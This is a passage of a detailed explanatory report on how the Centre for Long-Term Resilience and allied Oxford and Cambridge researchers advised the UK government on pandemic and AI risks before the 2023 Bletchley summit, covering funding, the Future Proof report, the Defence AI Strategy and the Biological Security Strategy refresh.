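# Biosecurity advisers and AI risk in the UK government before the 2023 Bletchley summit

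## The advisers, the departments and the national risk system

Between 2021 and 2023, a few British organisations that worked on both pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) advised the UK government on extreme risks, meaning threats of very high impact and wide reach. The main one was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank with separate teams for AI, risk management and biosecurity, which covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. Over the same period, the government rewrote its plan for biological threats, named AI in its national risk documents and set up a team to test advanced AI models. It hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

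CLTR had argued since 2021 that ministers should take extreme risks from AI seriously, and by late 2023 they did. But they also had other reasons to do so, above all the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the AI companies' own warnings. It is unclear whether biosecurity expertise helped to make advanced AI a national security priority, or only shaped how officials described and tested a danger that others had already brought to their attention.

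### From Alpenglow to CLTR

CLTR was originally called Alpenglow. The *ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED* entry at Companies House, the UK's company register, lists Angus Mercer as a director from 11 November 2019 and Sophie Dannreuther from 18 December 2020. According to Prospect's *The woman preparing the UK for extreme risks* (2022), a profile of Dannreuther, both left senior jobs in central government in November 2019 to set up the think tank. TIME magazine puts the founding in 2020, but the company record supports the earlier date, which means Covid-19 did not prompt the venture. The pandemic did give it an audience, though. Dannreuther told Prospect that people in government often knew little about extreme risks before Covid, and that afterwards many more had lived through one.

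Both founders came from policy work rather than biology or computer science. Mercer trained as a lawyer and worked in public affairs before joining the Department for International Development, first as a policy adviser and speechwriter in the Secretary of State's office and later as Head of External Affairs, according to a biography from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre to which both founders had ties. The centre's biography of Dannreuther says she worked in seven government departments, most recently as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office. The pair knew how a submission reaches a minister and relied on universities for technical knowledge. The Cambridge biographies say early CLTR "connects policymakers to leading academics".

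CLTR's focus also changed. Old versions of the think tank's entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, list its interests as AI, biosecurity and climate change. CLTR had dropped climate change by June 2021, when it published its first big report, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021). The report focused on biosecurity and AI because climate change and nuclear security already got more attention in policy circles.

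For two years, the founders were the only staff of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*, published in December 2021, reported that Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher on AI policy with a doctorate in behavioural science, would start as Head of AI Policy in March 2022. Gabriella Overödder would run operations while the team grew to six by that summer. James Ginns took over the risk management work a month after Whittlestone arrived. He came from outside this academic world and had been Chief Risk Officer of the airline Cathay Pacific, according to *CLTR appoints James Ginns as Head of Risk Management Policy*.

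CLTR first hired Sophie Rose, an epidemiologist from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, to build its biosecurity programme from nothing, according to the undated notice *CLTR appoints Sophie Rose to lead its biosecurity policy work*. Cassidy Nelson later became Head of Biosecurity Policy, when Rose was already Senior Biosecurity Policy Analyst. Nelson had practised as a public health doctor in Australia, consulted for the World Health Organization and co-led the biosecurity team at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*. References to what "CLTR's biosecurity lead" did in 2022 therefore probably mean Rose.

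The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) stayed small, with nine staff three months before Bletchley, according to Founders Pledge's August 2023 profile, *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. The profile recommended CLTR to donors and credited it with several changes in UK policy.

### Who paid

Most of the early money that can be traced came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs rounds in which a panel of advisers scores applicants and recommends gifts for wealthy donors to make. *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists a recommended $1,013,000 for Alpenglow Group Limited. *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists another $885,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) recommended a further $908,000 in the first half of 2022, bringing the total to $2,806,000. All three lists name Tallinn as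 the source and the Centre for Effective Altruism as the charity receiving the money for Alpenglow.

These are recommendations, and the fund warned in each announcement that some grants might not go through. But according to the EA Forum entry *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, CLTR had received over $2.8 million from the fund by June 2022, which matches the recommended total. The entry also lists $100,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund and, citing CLTR's 2022 annual report, over £1 million from an unnamed private foundation and $100,000 from the Powoki Foundation. On those figures, Tallinn supplied roughly two-thirds of the money.

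Some large grants to CLTR arrived only after the summit. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, announced $769,000 on 6 December 2023 (*Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)*, 2023). In August 2024 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker close to effective altruism, awarded £4 million over three years and promised to match up to £3 million that CLTR raised elsewhere (*The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, 2024). The Open Philanthropy grant cannot have paid for any of CLTR's work before Bletchley, which is relevant to press criticism of the funding ties around the summit.

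### Oxford, Cambridge and a small circle

CLTR drew its ideas from two university centres. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to study what it called big-picture questions for human civilisation. It closed on 16 April 2024. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the institute, in its parting statement, blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from the Faculty of Philosophy that housed it.

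In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues told Parliament that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge studies dangers that could end in human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn started it in 2012, according to an American Institute of Physics (AIP) article. Tallinn later became CLTR's chief early backer, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund round that first supported Alpenglow also recommended $145,000 from him for CSER and $478,000 for a joint project with FHI.

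People moved between the three bodies, or belonged to two at once. The table takes some of the names on *Future Proof*.

| Person | Position in June 2021 | Later link |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Senior Research Fellow, FHI | Wrote a joint FHI, CSER and CLTR paper in February 2022 |
| Angus Mercer | Chief Executive, CLTR; research affiliate, CSER | Co-author of the same paper |
| Cassidy Nelson | Acting co-lead of FHI's biosecurity group; CLTR board member | Head of Biosecurity Policy, CLTR |
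| Jess Whittlestone | Senior Research Fellow, CSER | Head of AI Policy, CLTR, from March 2022 |
| Jade Leung | Governance and policy adviser, OpenAI; CLTR board member | |

The joint paper, *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, 2022), had one author from each institution. Small research fields often have such overlaps, and there is nothing improper in them, but an official who heard the same warning from Oxford, Cambridge and a London think tank had not heard three independent opinions. Leung's row shows a further overlap, between the think tank's board and a company whose models the government would later want to test.

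### Who owned what in Whitehall

The Cabinet Office coordinates the other government departments. It runs the national risk assessment and serves the National Security Council, the committee of senior ministers that the prime minister chairs. As Ord and colleagues noted, the government told Parliament in March 2021 that it was still deciding who should be responsible for biological security in the long term. It also rejected a parliamentary committee's proposal for a dedicated national centre. By the time of the strategy refresh that ended in June 2023, the Cabinet Office was leading this work.

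In 2021 a different part of government handled AI policy, the Office for Artificial Intelligence, which the business and digital departments shared. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and an outside panel called the AI Council provided advice. These bodies spent most of their time on growth, skills and fairness. On 7 February 2023 Rishi Sunak, prime minister since the previous October, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and moved AI policy into it.

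The Prime Minister's Office at 10 Downing Street, or No 10, is small and runs few programmes, but it can make other departments set aside their current work. From 2023, DSIT housed an AI testing team whose head answered to both the prime minister and the science secretary.

This division of responsibilities makes it somewhat plausible at first sight that biosecurity advisers mattered for AI. Biological threats already had a route into the security side of government, while AI sat mostly with economic departments, so an organisation with experts in both could take an argument from one side to the other. By spring 2024, CLTR had contacts on both sides. It was advising DSIT policy teams on AI regulation and sending the Cabinet Office comments on draft risk assessments, according to its *Our Work*. But this was after Bletchley, when AI policy experts were much more welcome in government than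 in 2021.

### How the risk documents fit together

The National Security Risk Assessment is the government's classified ranking of the most serious acute risks to the UK, meaning single events such as a flood, a cyberattack or a pandemic. For each risk, the responsible department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a bad but believable version of the event. Officials and outside experts then estimate how likely it is over the next few years and how much damage it would do. The Cabinet Office plots all the risks on one grid of likelihood against impact, and emergency planners work from the result.

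The National Risk Register is the public version and leaves out sensitive detail. It is meant for local emergency services, charities, businesses and interested members of the public.

The Cabinet Office came to use a separate exercise to assess chronic risks, which are long-running challenges that wear down security or the economy. AI fits the method for acute risks badly. Officials can write a scenario for a flu pandemic and debate how likely it is. But AI might make many different events more likely, some of which have never happened, so officials must either pick one event or treat the whole subject as chronic. Ord and colleagues had complained in 2021 that extreme risks were hard to capture in the assessment.

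The Integrated Review is the government's overall statement of security, defence, development and foreign policy. Boris Johnson's government published it in March 2021, and Sunak's refreshed it in March 2023. The risk assessment estimates what could go wrong, while the review sets out what ministers intend to do and so bears more directly on money and diplomacy. The 2021 version promised attention to "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats" and a national resilience strategy, and CLTR could hold ministers to that wording. A danger may rank high on the risk assessment's grid but get little attention in the review, or the reverse.

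### Terms that are easy to confuse

CLTR uses *extreme risk* as an umbrella term. Ord and colleagues applied it to high-impact threats with global reach, including two narrower categories. A global catastrophic risk could cause enormous loss of life across the world, with a tenth of humanity as a common rough threshold. An existential risk could cause extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. CLTR's *About* page uses the broad term, and its examples include AI-engineered pandemics, which involve both halves of the think tank's work, AI and biosecurity.

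In 2023, the government used *frontier AI* to mean general-purpose AI models that could do many kinds of task and that matched or exceeded the most capable models then available. Researchers used the term slightly differently. The paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) reserved it for highly capable models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The government's definition was based only on capability, so whether a model was dangerous remained to be tested. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which started inside FHI, lists the paper among Whittlestone's publications in its *Jess Whittlestone* profile.

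*Biological misuse* is the deliberate use of biology to cause harm, which excludes natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. AI could contribute to it in two ways. A general chatbot might help someone with little training to find, understand and follow instructions. An *AI-enabled biological tool*, a system built for biology such as one that predicts or designs proteins, might let a skilled scientist make something more harmful than anything found in nature. Most of these tools are much smaller than frontier models, and they come from university laboratories as well as companies. A policy aimed only at frontier AI can therefore fail to cover them.

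### What would count as a priority, and as influence

A government's statement that a subject is a priority is weaker evidence than a named place in the risk documents, a responsible minister, a budget, a staffed unit or a summit. An entry in a risk register takes a page and some negotiation between departments, whereas a unit needs salaries for years and a summit could damage the prime minister's reputation if other countries don't attend. In mid-2021 AI already had units and public money, but mostly for economic reasons. The change to look for is the government making the same commitments for security reasons.

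An adviser can contribute to such a change through agenda-setting, framing or specification. For example, a resident sets the agenda by collecting signatures until the town council agrees to discuss a dangerous road junction it has never considered. If the council is already going to discuss the junction because a lorry has just demolished the bus shelter, and the highways officer thinks of it as a traffic-flow problem, a local doctor can change the framing by persuading councillors to think about children walking to school. If the council has already voted money for child safety, an engineer can supply the specification by persuading it to build a raised crossing instead of putting up a cheaper warning sign.

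Each claim needs its own proof. The resident has to show that the council was ignoring the junction before the petition, and that no lorry came first. The doctor has to show that councillors began to talk about schoolchildren only after their conversation. The engineer can point to a dated drawing. For the advisers on AI, the release of ChatGPT is the obvious alternative explanation, like the lorry, so the order of events matters a great deal.

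### Events from June 2021 to November 2023

- **June 2021:** CLTR publishes *Future Proof*.
- **22 September 2021:** The government publishes its National AI Strategy.
- **7 February 2022:** Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer publish their joint paper on the planned resilience strategy.
- **March 2022:** Whittlestone joins CLTR to lead its AI work.
- **15 June 2022:** The Ministry of Defence publishes its Defence AI Strategy.
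- **22 September 2022:** CLTR issues policy proposals on AI, biosecurity and risk management.
- **25 October 2022:** Rishi Sunak becomes prime minister.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **19 December 2022:** The Cabinet Office publishes the UK Government Resilience Framework.
- **7 February 2023:** Sunak creates DSIT.
- **13 March 2023:** The government publishes the Integrated Review Refresh.
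- **29 March 2023:** DSIT publishes its white paper on AI regulation.
- **24 April 2023:** Ministers commit an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce.
- **24 May 2023:** Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
- **7 June 2023:** The government announces that the UK will host a global summit on AI safety.
- **12 June 2023:** The government publishes the refreshed Biological Security Strategy.
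- **18 June 2023:** The investor Ian Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce.
- **3 August 2023:** The Cabinet Office publishes the 2023 National Risk Register.
- **7 September 2023:** The taskforce, now the Frontier AI Taskforce, publishes its first progress report.
- **18 October 2023:** CLTR publishes a paper on AI and the development of biological weapons.
- **1–2 November 2023:** The AI Safety Summit meets at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute.

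## The 2021 Future Proof report: pandemics and AI in one argument to ministers

### Before the report: a submission about biology

In September 2020, a few months into the pandemic, Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute submitted evidence to the government's Integrated Review. He had written a well-known book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, but his submission dealt only with biological threats. Bostrom (2020), in *Integrated Review*, asked ministers to treat biological weapons as a security problem on the scale of nuclear weapons, to regulate the machines that make DNA to order, and to introduce metagenomic sequencing across the country within five years. This technique reads all the DNA in a patient's sample and compares it with known pathogens, so doctors could spot a new disease in the first few patients. He mentioned AI once, as a tool for tracing who had engineered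 a pathogen.

In its review, *Global Britain in a Competitive Age*, the UK Government promised to prepare for unlikely catastrophes, review responsibility for biosecurity and re-examine the methods behind the National Security Risk Assessment. Most of the health commitments, such as faster vaccines and a check on stockpiles of protective equipment, concerned natural disease. In *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues complained that the review barely mentioned laboratory leaks and bioweapons, gave far more space to nuclear weapons and was "surprisingly light on AI".

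A year into Covid, the government would have reviewed biosecurity even without Bostrom's submission, so the overlap between the two is weak evidence that he influenced the review. But ministers had now promised to plan for catastrophes and had not decided which ones. Future Proof, which CLTR's founders wrote with Toby Ord of Bostrom's institute, proposed pandemics and AI.

### From Covid to AI in four steps

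*Future Proof*, which CLTR published on 2 June 2021, argues that ministers should reform now because technology is making extreme risks worse, the government neglects them, and Covid has opened a short period in which reform is possible.

Ord and colleagues argued that technology had made people a bigger threat to humanity than nature, starting with the first atomic bomb. They took their estimate of the danger from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. Ord's *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk* (2021) breaks this figure down into about 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with those of humans), which made AI the biggest danger of all.

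These estimates are one philosopher's judgement, though. In *Three lines of defence*, an earlier version for a House of Lords committee, Ord called them "rough personal estimates" and warned that other experts would differ. The later working paper kept "rough", dropped the warning and changed "I estimate" to "I calculate".

*Future Proof* used colours to rate how much attention the government already gave each subject: green for extensive, amber for some and red for almost none. Biosecurity got amber/red and AI got amber, a slightly better rating. The evidence of neglect was strong for disease. The latest National Risk Register had expected a new infectious disease to kill up to 100 people, and the pandemic plans assumed influenza and had no provision for a lockdown. The report had no failed AI plan to cite. It praised the government for setting up several AI advisory bodies but criticised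 it for spending very little on the full range of dangers that worried safety researchers.

Future Proof based its case for urgency on a comparison with 1945, when Britain came out of a war and built the National Health Service. Covid had cost over £300 billion in 2020 alone, and the report argued that it had made the public want to prevent the next disaster, but that this "social immune response" would fade as antibodies do. It asked ministers to act within twelve months and costed many of its proposals for the coming spending review.

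Covid was good evidence that officials prepare badly for rare disasters, but not that AI is dangerous. To support the claim about AI, Ord and colleagues cited a survey in which scientists' median date for human-level AI was 2040. They also described three kinds of harm: misuse such as fake videos, accidents such as a self-driving car crash, and slow changes to society such as mass unemployment. They did not discuss the idea that AI might help someone make a pathogen, which became prominent in 2023. They did write that risky AI research deserves the same caution as experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Otherwise, they linked AI and pandemics by calling both extreme risks and proposing the same reforms of government for both.

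That broad label probably made it easier to win support for action on AI. Seven public figures supplied quotations for the opening pages, including a former defence secretary and a former American official who had worked on biological defence. One mentioned biosecurity and none mentioned AI. In a short post on CLTR's website, Ord and Dannreuther included AI in a list of threats, but the only technology they asked ministers to control was DNA synthesis.

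### What the authors asked for

The main proposals on the two subjects pair up fairly well.

| Aim | Biosecurity | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the threat | One body responsible for all biological threats (£1 million a year) | A team to track AI progress and its effects (£600,000 a year) |
| Bring in expertise | A Biosecurity Leadership Council, and a liaison officer between biologists and the security services (£1 million a year) | A scheme to place AI specialists in Parliament and the civil service (£1.5 million a year) |
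| Catch problems early | A prize for software that turns metagenomic data into results a doctor can use (£3 million, once) | Stress tests throughout the life of AI and computer systems (£200,000 a year) |
| Limit dangerous uses | Screening of all orders for synthetic DNA, and regulation of the machines that make it (no cost given) | A ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (no cost given) |
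| Pay for research | More applied biosecurity research (no figure) | Free computing power for AI safety research and socially useful projects (£35 million a year) |

The AI proposal for computing power would have cost more than four times as much as everything else in the table combined, though the report got a hearing because of a pandemic.

Officials could have adopted some of the report's recommendations almost as written. For DNA screening, Ord and colleagues named a set of guidelines, proposed extending them to imported orders, and called for regulation if the companies failed to police themselves. They also specified the prize's amount and the condition for winning it. On AI, their clearest requests were the nuclear ban and a change to the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Under the existing definition, a weapon counted as autonomous only if it could understand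 "higher-level intent", which no system in development could do.

Other proposals were loose enough that almost any reform would have satisfied them. Future Proof proposed giving responsibility for biological threats to either a new national centre or the UK Health Security Agency, which the government was already creating. It also called for more AI safety research and listed four topics, but did not specify how much funding they should receive.

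Bostrom's submission nine months earlier had included several of the same biosecurity proposals, among them the leadership council, the liaison officer and the controls on DNA synthesis. The government's 2023 Biological Security Strategy included a leadership council, but this is at least as much evidence of the Oxford researchers' influence as of CLTR's.

### Three lines of defence

The most ambitious proposal applied to every extreme risk. Ord wanted the government to adopt the "three lines of defence" that banks commonly use to manage risk, at a cost of £8.26 million a year. In a bank, the people who make the loans are responsible for the risk of losing the money, a separate department under a chief risk officer checks their work, and independent auditors check both.

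He proposed that eight small units inside existing departments manage the risks. A Chief Risk Officer would oversee the units and could make a named minister responsible for a risk and demand a better plan. A National Extreme Risks Institute outside government would carry out audits.

Ord's working paper proposes a Biological Security Unit in the health department, with six officials and a budget of £514,000 a year. The unit would be responsible for risks such as someone ordering the DNA of a dangerous virus from a commercial supplier. One of the six might work full-time on DNA screening. A biosecurity official in the Chief Risk Officer's team would check whether the screening rules were good enough. A biologist at the institute could look for ways round them, such as buying from abroad or making the DNA on a desktop machine, and report any gaps to the Chief Risk Officer.

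If a company were building an AI system that it might not be able to control, an AI Risk Unit in the business department would own the risk. The unit would have three officials, two of them coordinators, and £260,000 a year to follow AI research and recruit technical staff. An AI official in the Chief Risk Officer's team would ask whether the department would notice a dangerous system in time, and an AI expert at the institute would test the answer.

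Ord's scheme suits pandemics better than AI. A lender can refuse a loan, and the health department could at least draft a rule on DNA orders that other officials would know how to enforce. The business department, however, was responsible for helping AI companies grow and had no power to stop one from training a model, so the scheme would have given AI risk only a weak owner in government. It would also have put AI and biosecurity specialists in the same oversight team, which might have helped with a danger that involved both, though Ord did not discuss such a case.

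Ord and colleagues anticipated the objection that three separate bodies would fail to coordinate. They argued that poor coordination was a smaller problem in government than having no one clearly accountable for bad plans, and they added an oversight committee to bring the three bodies together.

The version that Ord sent to the Lords had a Deputy National Security Adviser in place of the Chief Risk Officer. Ord also told the Lords that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million and that about twenty experts had expressed interest in leading or working in the new bodies. So some of the people who wanted the government to create these jobs were also willing to help fund and fill them. Ord left this offer out of his summary of the published proposal.

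### The Clifford interview and the press

A week after *Future Proof* came out, Matt Clifford interviewed three of its contributors on his podcast. Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people who want to start technology businesses, and in 2023 he became the Prime Minister's representative for the Bletchley summit. His guests were Mercer, Dannreuther and Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. In the episode notes, Clifford promised "a particular focus on biosecurity". None of the specialists who had contributed to the AI chapter took part.

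The interview shows that Clifford had talked to CLTR's founders and heard their argument almost eighteen months before ChatGPT was released. It is weak evidence that they shaped his views on AI, because a technology investor had plenty of other ways to hear about the subject, and podcast hosts tend to invite people whose subject already interests them. The notes contain nothing about later contact. At most, Clifford, as one of the summit team's leaders, may have remembered CLTR's staff as people who knew about pandemics when they approached the team in 2023.

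The press liked the report's pairing of pandemics and AI, and Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) gave a better reason for it than the report had. Biotechnology and AI are both "dual-use", meaning they can serve good or bad purposes, and private companies and many individuals can get hold of them. Few countries, by contrast, can build a nuclear bomb, and a country that uses one invites its own destruction. The similarity between biotechnology and AI matters for policy because controls designed for a handful of governments will not work on thousands of laboratories.

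Tom Chivers, a science writer sympathetic to the report, thought the public would easily accept the danger of an engineered pandemic, partly because the theory that Covid had leaked from a laboratory was gaining support (Chivers 2021). AI might still seem "too much like science fiction". He also worried that governments would prepare very well for another Covid but not for other disasters. Ord answered, "We need to look beyond the next coronavirus."

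Ord's answer is a good reply to a government that only wants more masks and vaccines. In his view, Britain had planned for influenza and then faced a coronavirus, and planning only for coronaviruses would repeat the mistake. Adding AI to the list of risks was part of his remedy. But the same reasoning counts against focusing on any two risks. If the next catastrophe is hard to predict, ministers might do better to spend the money on things that help in most emergencies, such as spare hospital beds and backup power.

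The pairing may also have given forecasts about AI more authority than they deserved. Epidemiologists can study past pandemics and the viruses that caused them, but there has been no AI catastrophe to study. When one report covers both risks under a single figure of one in six, a minister may assume that the evidence is equally good for each. Chivers found that only about a third of the researchers had responded to the surveys behind the AI forecasts. But he thought that even if the results were ten times too high, the chance of AI devastating the world within his children's lifetimes would be above 1 per cent, which was enough to justify spending.

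Ord and colleagues similarly argued that the reforms were cheap insurance. That argument works for a £600,000 tracking team, which would be worth having even if the forecasts were badly wrong. Biosecurity researchers contributed to one chapter and AI policy researchers to the other, so no virologist was vouching for claims about AI. Pandemic science doesn't settle the biological half of the argument either, because no past outbreak can confirm Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics are over 300 times as likely as natural ones to destroy humanity's future.

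### Ministers and peers respond

The clearest sign that a minister had taken in the pairing of pandemics and AI came in July 2021, when the Cabinet Office asked for evidence on its planned resilience strategy. Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, wrote that the government should follow the work of the "Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity" on "the prospects of humanity against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters". She listed AI first, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. She got the institute's name slightly wrong and did not mention CLTR, at least in the passage that Ord and colleagues quoted in their joint paper of February 2022.

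That September, the government said in its National AI Strategy that it took seriously the long-term risk of AI that matched human abilities but did not share human aims. Ord and colleagues noted that this was the first such statement. Neither Mordaunt's remarks nor the strategy came with a unit or a budget to address the danger they described.

Support also came from a House of Lords select committee, which called for a government Chief Risk Officer in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (December 2021). Two of its members, Martin Rees and Des Browne, had supplied quotations for *Future Proof*, so the endorsement was only partly independent. The committee also disagreed with CLTR on a basic point. It wanted the government to spend less effort on forecasting separate risks and more on general resilience, according to PreventionWeb's summary, *Preparing for extreme risks*.

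Ord, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer took advantage of this mood in their short joint paper, which mostly repeats *Future Proof* with a few practical additions. They wanted the National Security Risk Assessment to look well beyond two years ahead, to make room for threats such as advanced AI. They asked for a new National Centre for Biosecurity, but on AI they mainly asked ministers to build on promises already in the National AI Strategy. They also claimed that the three lines model was "already being explored across Whitehall", without saying by whom.

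### The Defence AI Strategy

CLTR's supporters cite the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (June 2022) as one of the organisation's successes on AI. Most of the strategy is about getting the armed forces to use AI quickly, but the ministry also promised to keep a broad view of the dangers, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise". It used these words in the summary and again in a section on future security policy, where it added that its risk management should allow for the uncertainty.

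CLTR can fairly claim some credit for this. A week later, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues wrote in *The UK Defence AI Strategy* that they had commented on parts of earlier drafts, and they listed the sentence on existential risk among commitments that "reflect our recommendations". They did not publish the comments, so outsiders cannot tell whether they supplied the phrase or only approved of it. The ministry did know of CLTR, although it listed the think tank as part of Oxford University. Government data-ethics specialists were also involved, and developed the accompanying ethical principles with the ministry, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022).

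*Future Proof* asked for testing throughout the life of an AI system, and the ministry accepted that principle. The report also asked for a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. The ministry instead promised that humans would keep political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves it free to use AI there.

Biosecurity had no visible part in any of this. The Ministry of Defence said biotechnology might combine with AI to produce new military capabilities, and it warned of new weapons of mass destruction, but it did not connect the two points. The response Whittlestone wrote with six co-authors from the Cambridge centre and the Centre for the Governance of AI contains no argument about disease or biological weapons.

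In 2021, Ord used the failures of Covid planning to argue for the three lines model. A year later, his colleagues, including Whittlestone, asked the ministry to consider the model and to set up a panel on extreme risks. They recommended the model as best practice in the private sector and did not mention the pandemic.

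## The Biological Security Strategy refresh and its treatment of AI

In 2022, the Cabinet Office was rewriting the national plan for biological threats while the Ministry of Defence was writing an AI strategy that did not cover biosecurity. The Cabinet Office's work gave CLTR its best opportunity to connect the two subjects, because CLTR's biosecurity staff were advising the officials who would write about engineered pathogens, and it also employed AI specialists. If biosecurity advisers brought AI into national security policy, there should be some evidence of it in the new Biological Security Strategy.

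The government published the first Biological Security Strategy in July 2018 and promised in the Integrated Review to refresh it. The refreshed strategy came out on 12 June 2023, five days after ministers announced the AI summit.

### The call for evidence

The UK Government opened its call for evidence, *Biological Security Strategy* (2022), on 16 February. The Cabinet Office wanted expert views on pandemics, antibiotic resistance, biological attacks, laboratory accidents, and diseases of animals and plants. Officials did not mention AI, but they asked which threats the country faced now, in five years and in ten, which gave anyone worried about AI an obvious place to raise it.

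In its consultation, the Cabinet Office asked whether the UK should have "a single accountable role or body" for all biological threats. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy had already recommended a dedicated national centre in *Biosecurity and national security* in December 2020, and CLTR had made a similar proposal in *Future Proof*. So the Cabinet Office was considering one of CLTR's main ideas before the consultation began, though CLTR was not the first to suggest it.

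In June 2022 officials summarised the replies in a second document with the same main title, the UK Government's *Biological Security Strategy* (2022). They had received 61 responses on behalf of 118 people and organisations, nearly half of them from universities and research bodies. Thirty-one per cent favoured the single role or body and 54 per cent skipped the question, so about two-thirds of those who answered supported it. Some respondents worried that a new body would add bureaucracy, spread expertise too thinly or concentrate on one kind of risk, and preferred to strengthen what already existed.

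Most replies concerned natural disease. Respondents also thought accidents and misuse were becoming more likely, partly because biotechnology was advancing fast and merging with other technologies. AI appears once in the summary, in a passage on training, as an example of a field whose researchers needed to learn how others could misuse biology. By comparison, a tenth of the responses discussed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began eight days after the call opened. Officials chose what went into the summary, so individual replies may have discussed AI in more depth.

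The government planned to publish the strategy in autumn 2022. It was more than six months late, and in the meantime Britain changed prime minister twice and OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Cambridge, CLTR and the roundtables

Eleven academics, led by a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sent the Cabinet Office a joint reply in March 2022. In *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry on The Biological Security*, Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues (2022) asked for a national coordinating body and quoted both the parliamentary committee and *Future Proof* in support. They wanted the body to do more to involve people outside government than either had proposed. A steering committee would set up working groups on new technologies, and an outreach office would deal with companies and universities. The body's first jobs would be to assess the security of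 research projects from start to finish, bring in academics and civil society groups, and teach biosecurity to scientists who had never thought about it.

One of the eleven was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, acting director of the centre, which was known for its work on AI risk. He had just co-written the February paper asking ministers to plan for extreme risks, including AI. The researchers were free to choose which threats to write about, but the body of their submission mentions AI only in a quotation from the World Health Organization, which lists it with chemistry, nanotechnology and neuroscience. The notes cite a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh had co-written on tracking AI progress, but only to support advice on forecasting methods.

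In May, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk posted another reply, *Submission of Evidence for the Biological Security Strategy Call for Evidence* (2022). Two of its three authors had also signed the first reply. Officials received plenty of advice from elsewhere, including the Royal Society of Biology (2022), which represents learned societies and individual scientists across the biosciences.

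In the week the government published the strategy, CLTR's biosecurity team and colleagues from Cambridge and Oxford issued a joint assessment, *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*. In it, Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had contributed to the call for evidence and then joined a series of roundtables with the Cabinet Office's Biological Security team. The roundtables are better evidence of access than the written contribution, because anyone could answer the call but officials chose whom to invite. The assessment does not record when the meetings took place, who else attended or what anyone proposed, so it is not much help in tracing particular ideas.

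In February 2023, while officials were finishing the text, CLTR also published an opinion piece in the *Financial Times* arguing that the strategy would need an implementation plan. It had already made this point to two official inquiries.

The government's press release announcing the strategy on 12 June quoted four people: Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, who launched the strategy; the government's chief scientific adviser; the head of the UK Health Security Agency; and Cassidy Nelson of CLTR, the only one from outside government. Nelson welcomed the strategy's "built-in accountability measures" and asked for sustained funding.

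Officials evidently knew CLTR well and valued its approval. Nelson's quotation in the press release is much weaker evidence that CLTR changed the strategy, because press officers usually collect friendly quotations after ministers have agreed the text. Neither the quotation nor the rest of the press release mentions AI.

### What the advisers asked for and what they got

The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) has fifteen "outcomes" to reach by 2030, each with a lead department. The table covers the requests Rose and colleagues said the government had met, and others CLTR had made in *Future Proof* and elsewhere.

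| What the advisers wanted | What the government promised | Result | Who else had asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead minister | The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a Cabinet Office minister, reporting to Parliament every year | Adopted | Respondents who wanted clear accountability |
| A senior responsible official | One official to oversee the whole strategy and answer to that minister | Adopted | The same respondents |
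| A national centre for biosecurity | A coordination unit in the Cabinet Office | Softened | Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy; Hobson and colleagues |
| Independent audit of the government's plans | An advisory board of outside experts | Softened | Hobson and colleagues, who wanted outside oversight |
| A Biosecurity Leadership Council | A council of government, industry and academia | Adopted | Bostrom, in 2020 |
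| Regular exercises, with action on the results | National and smaller exercises, and a central record of lessons | Adopted | Hobson and colleagues |
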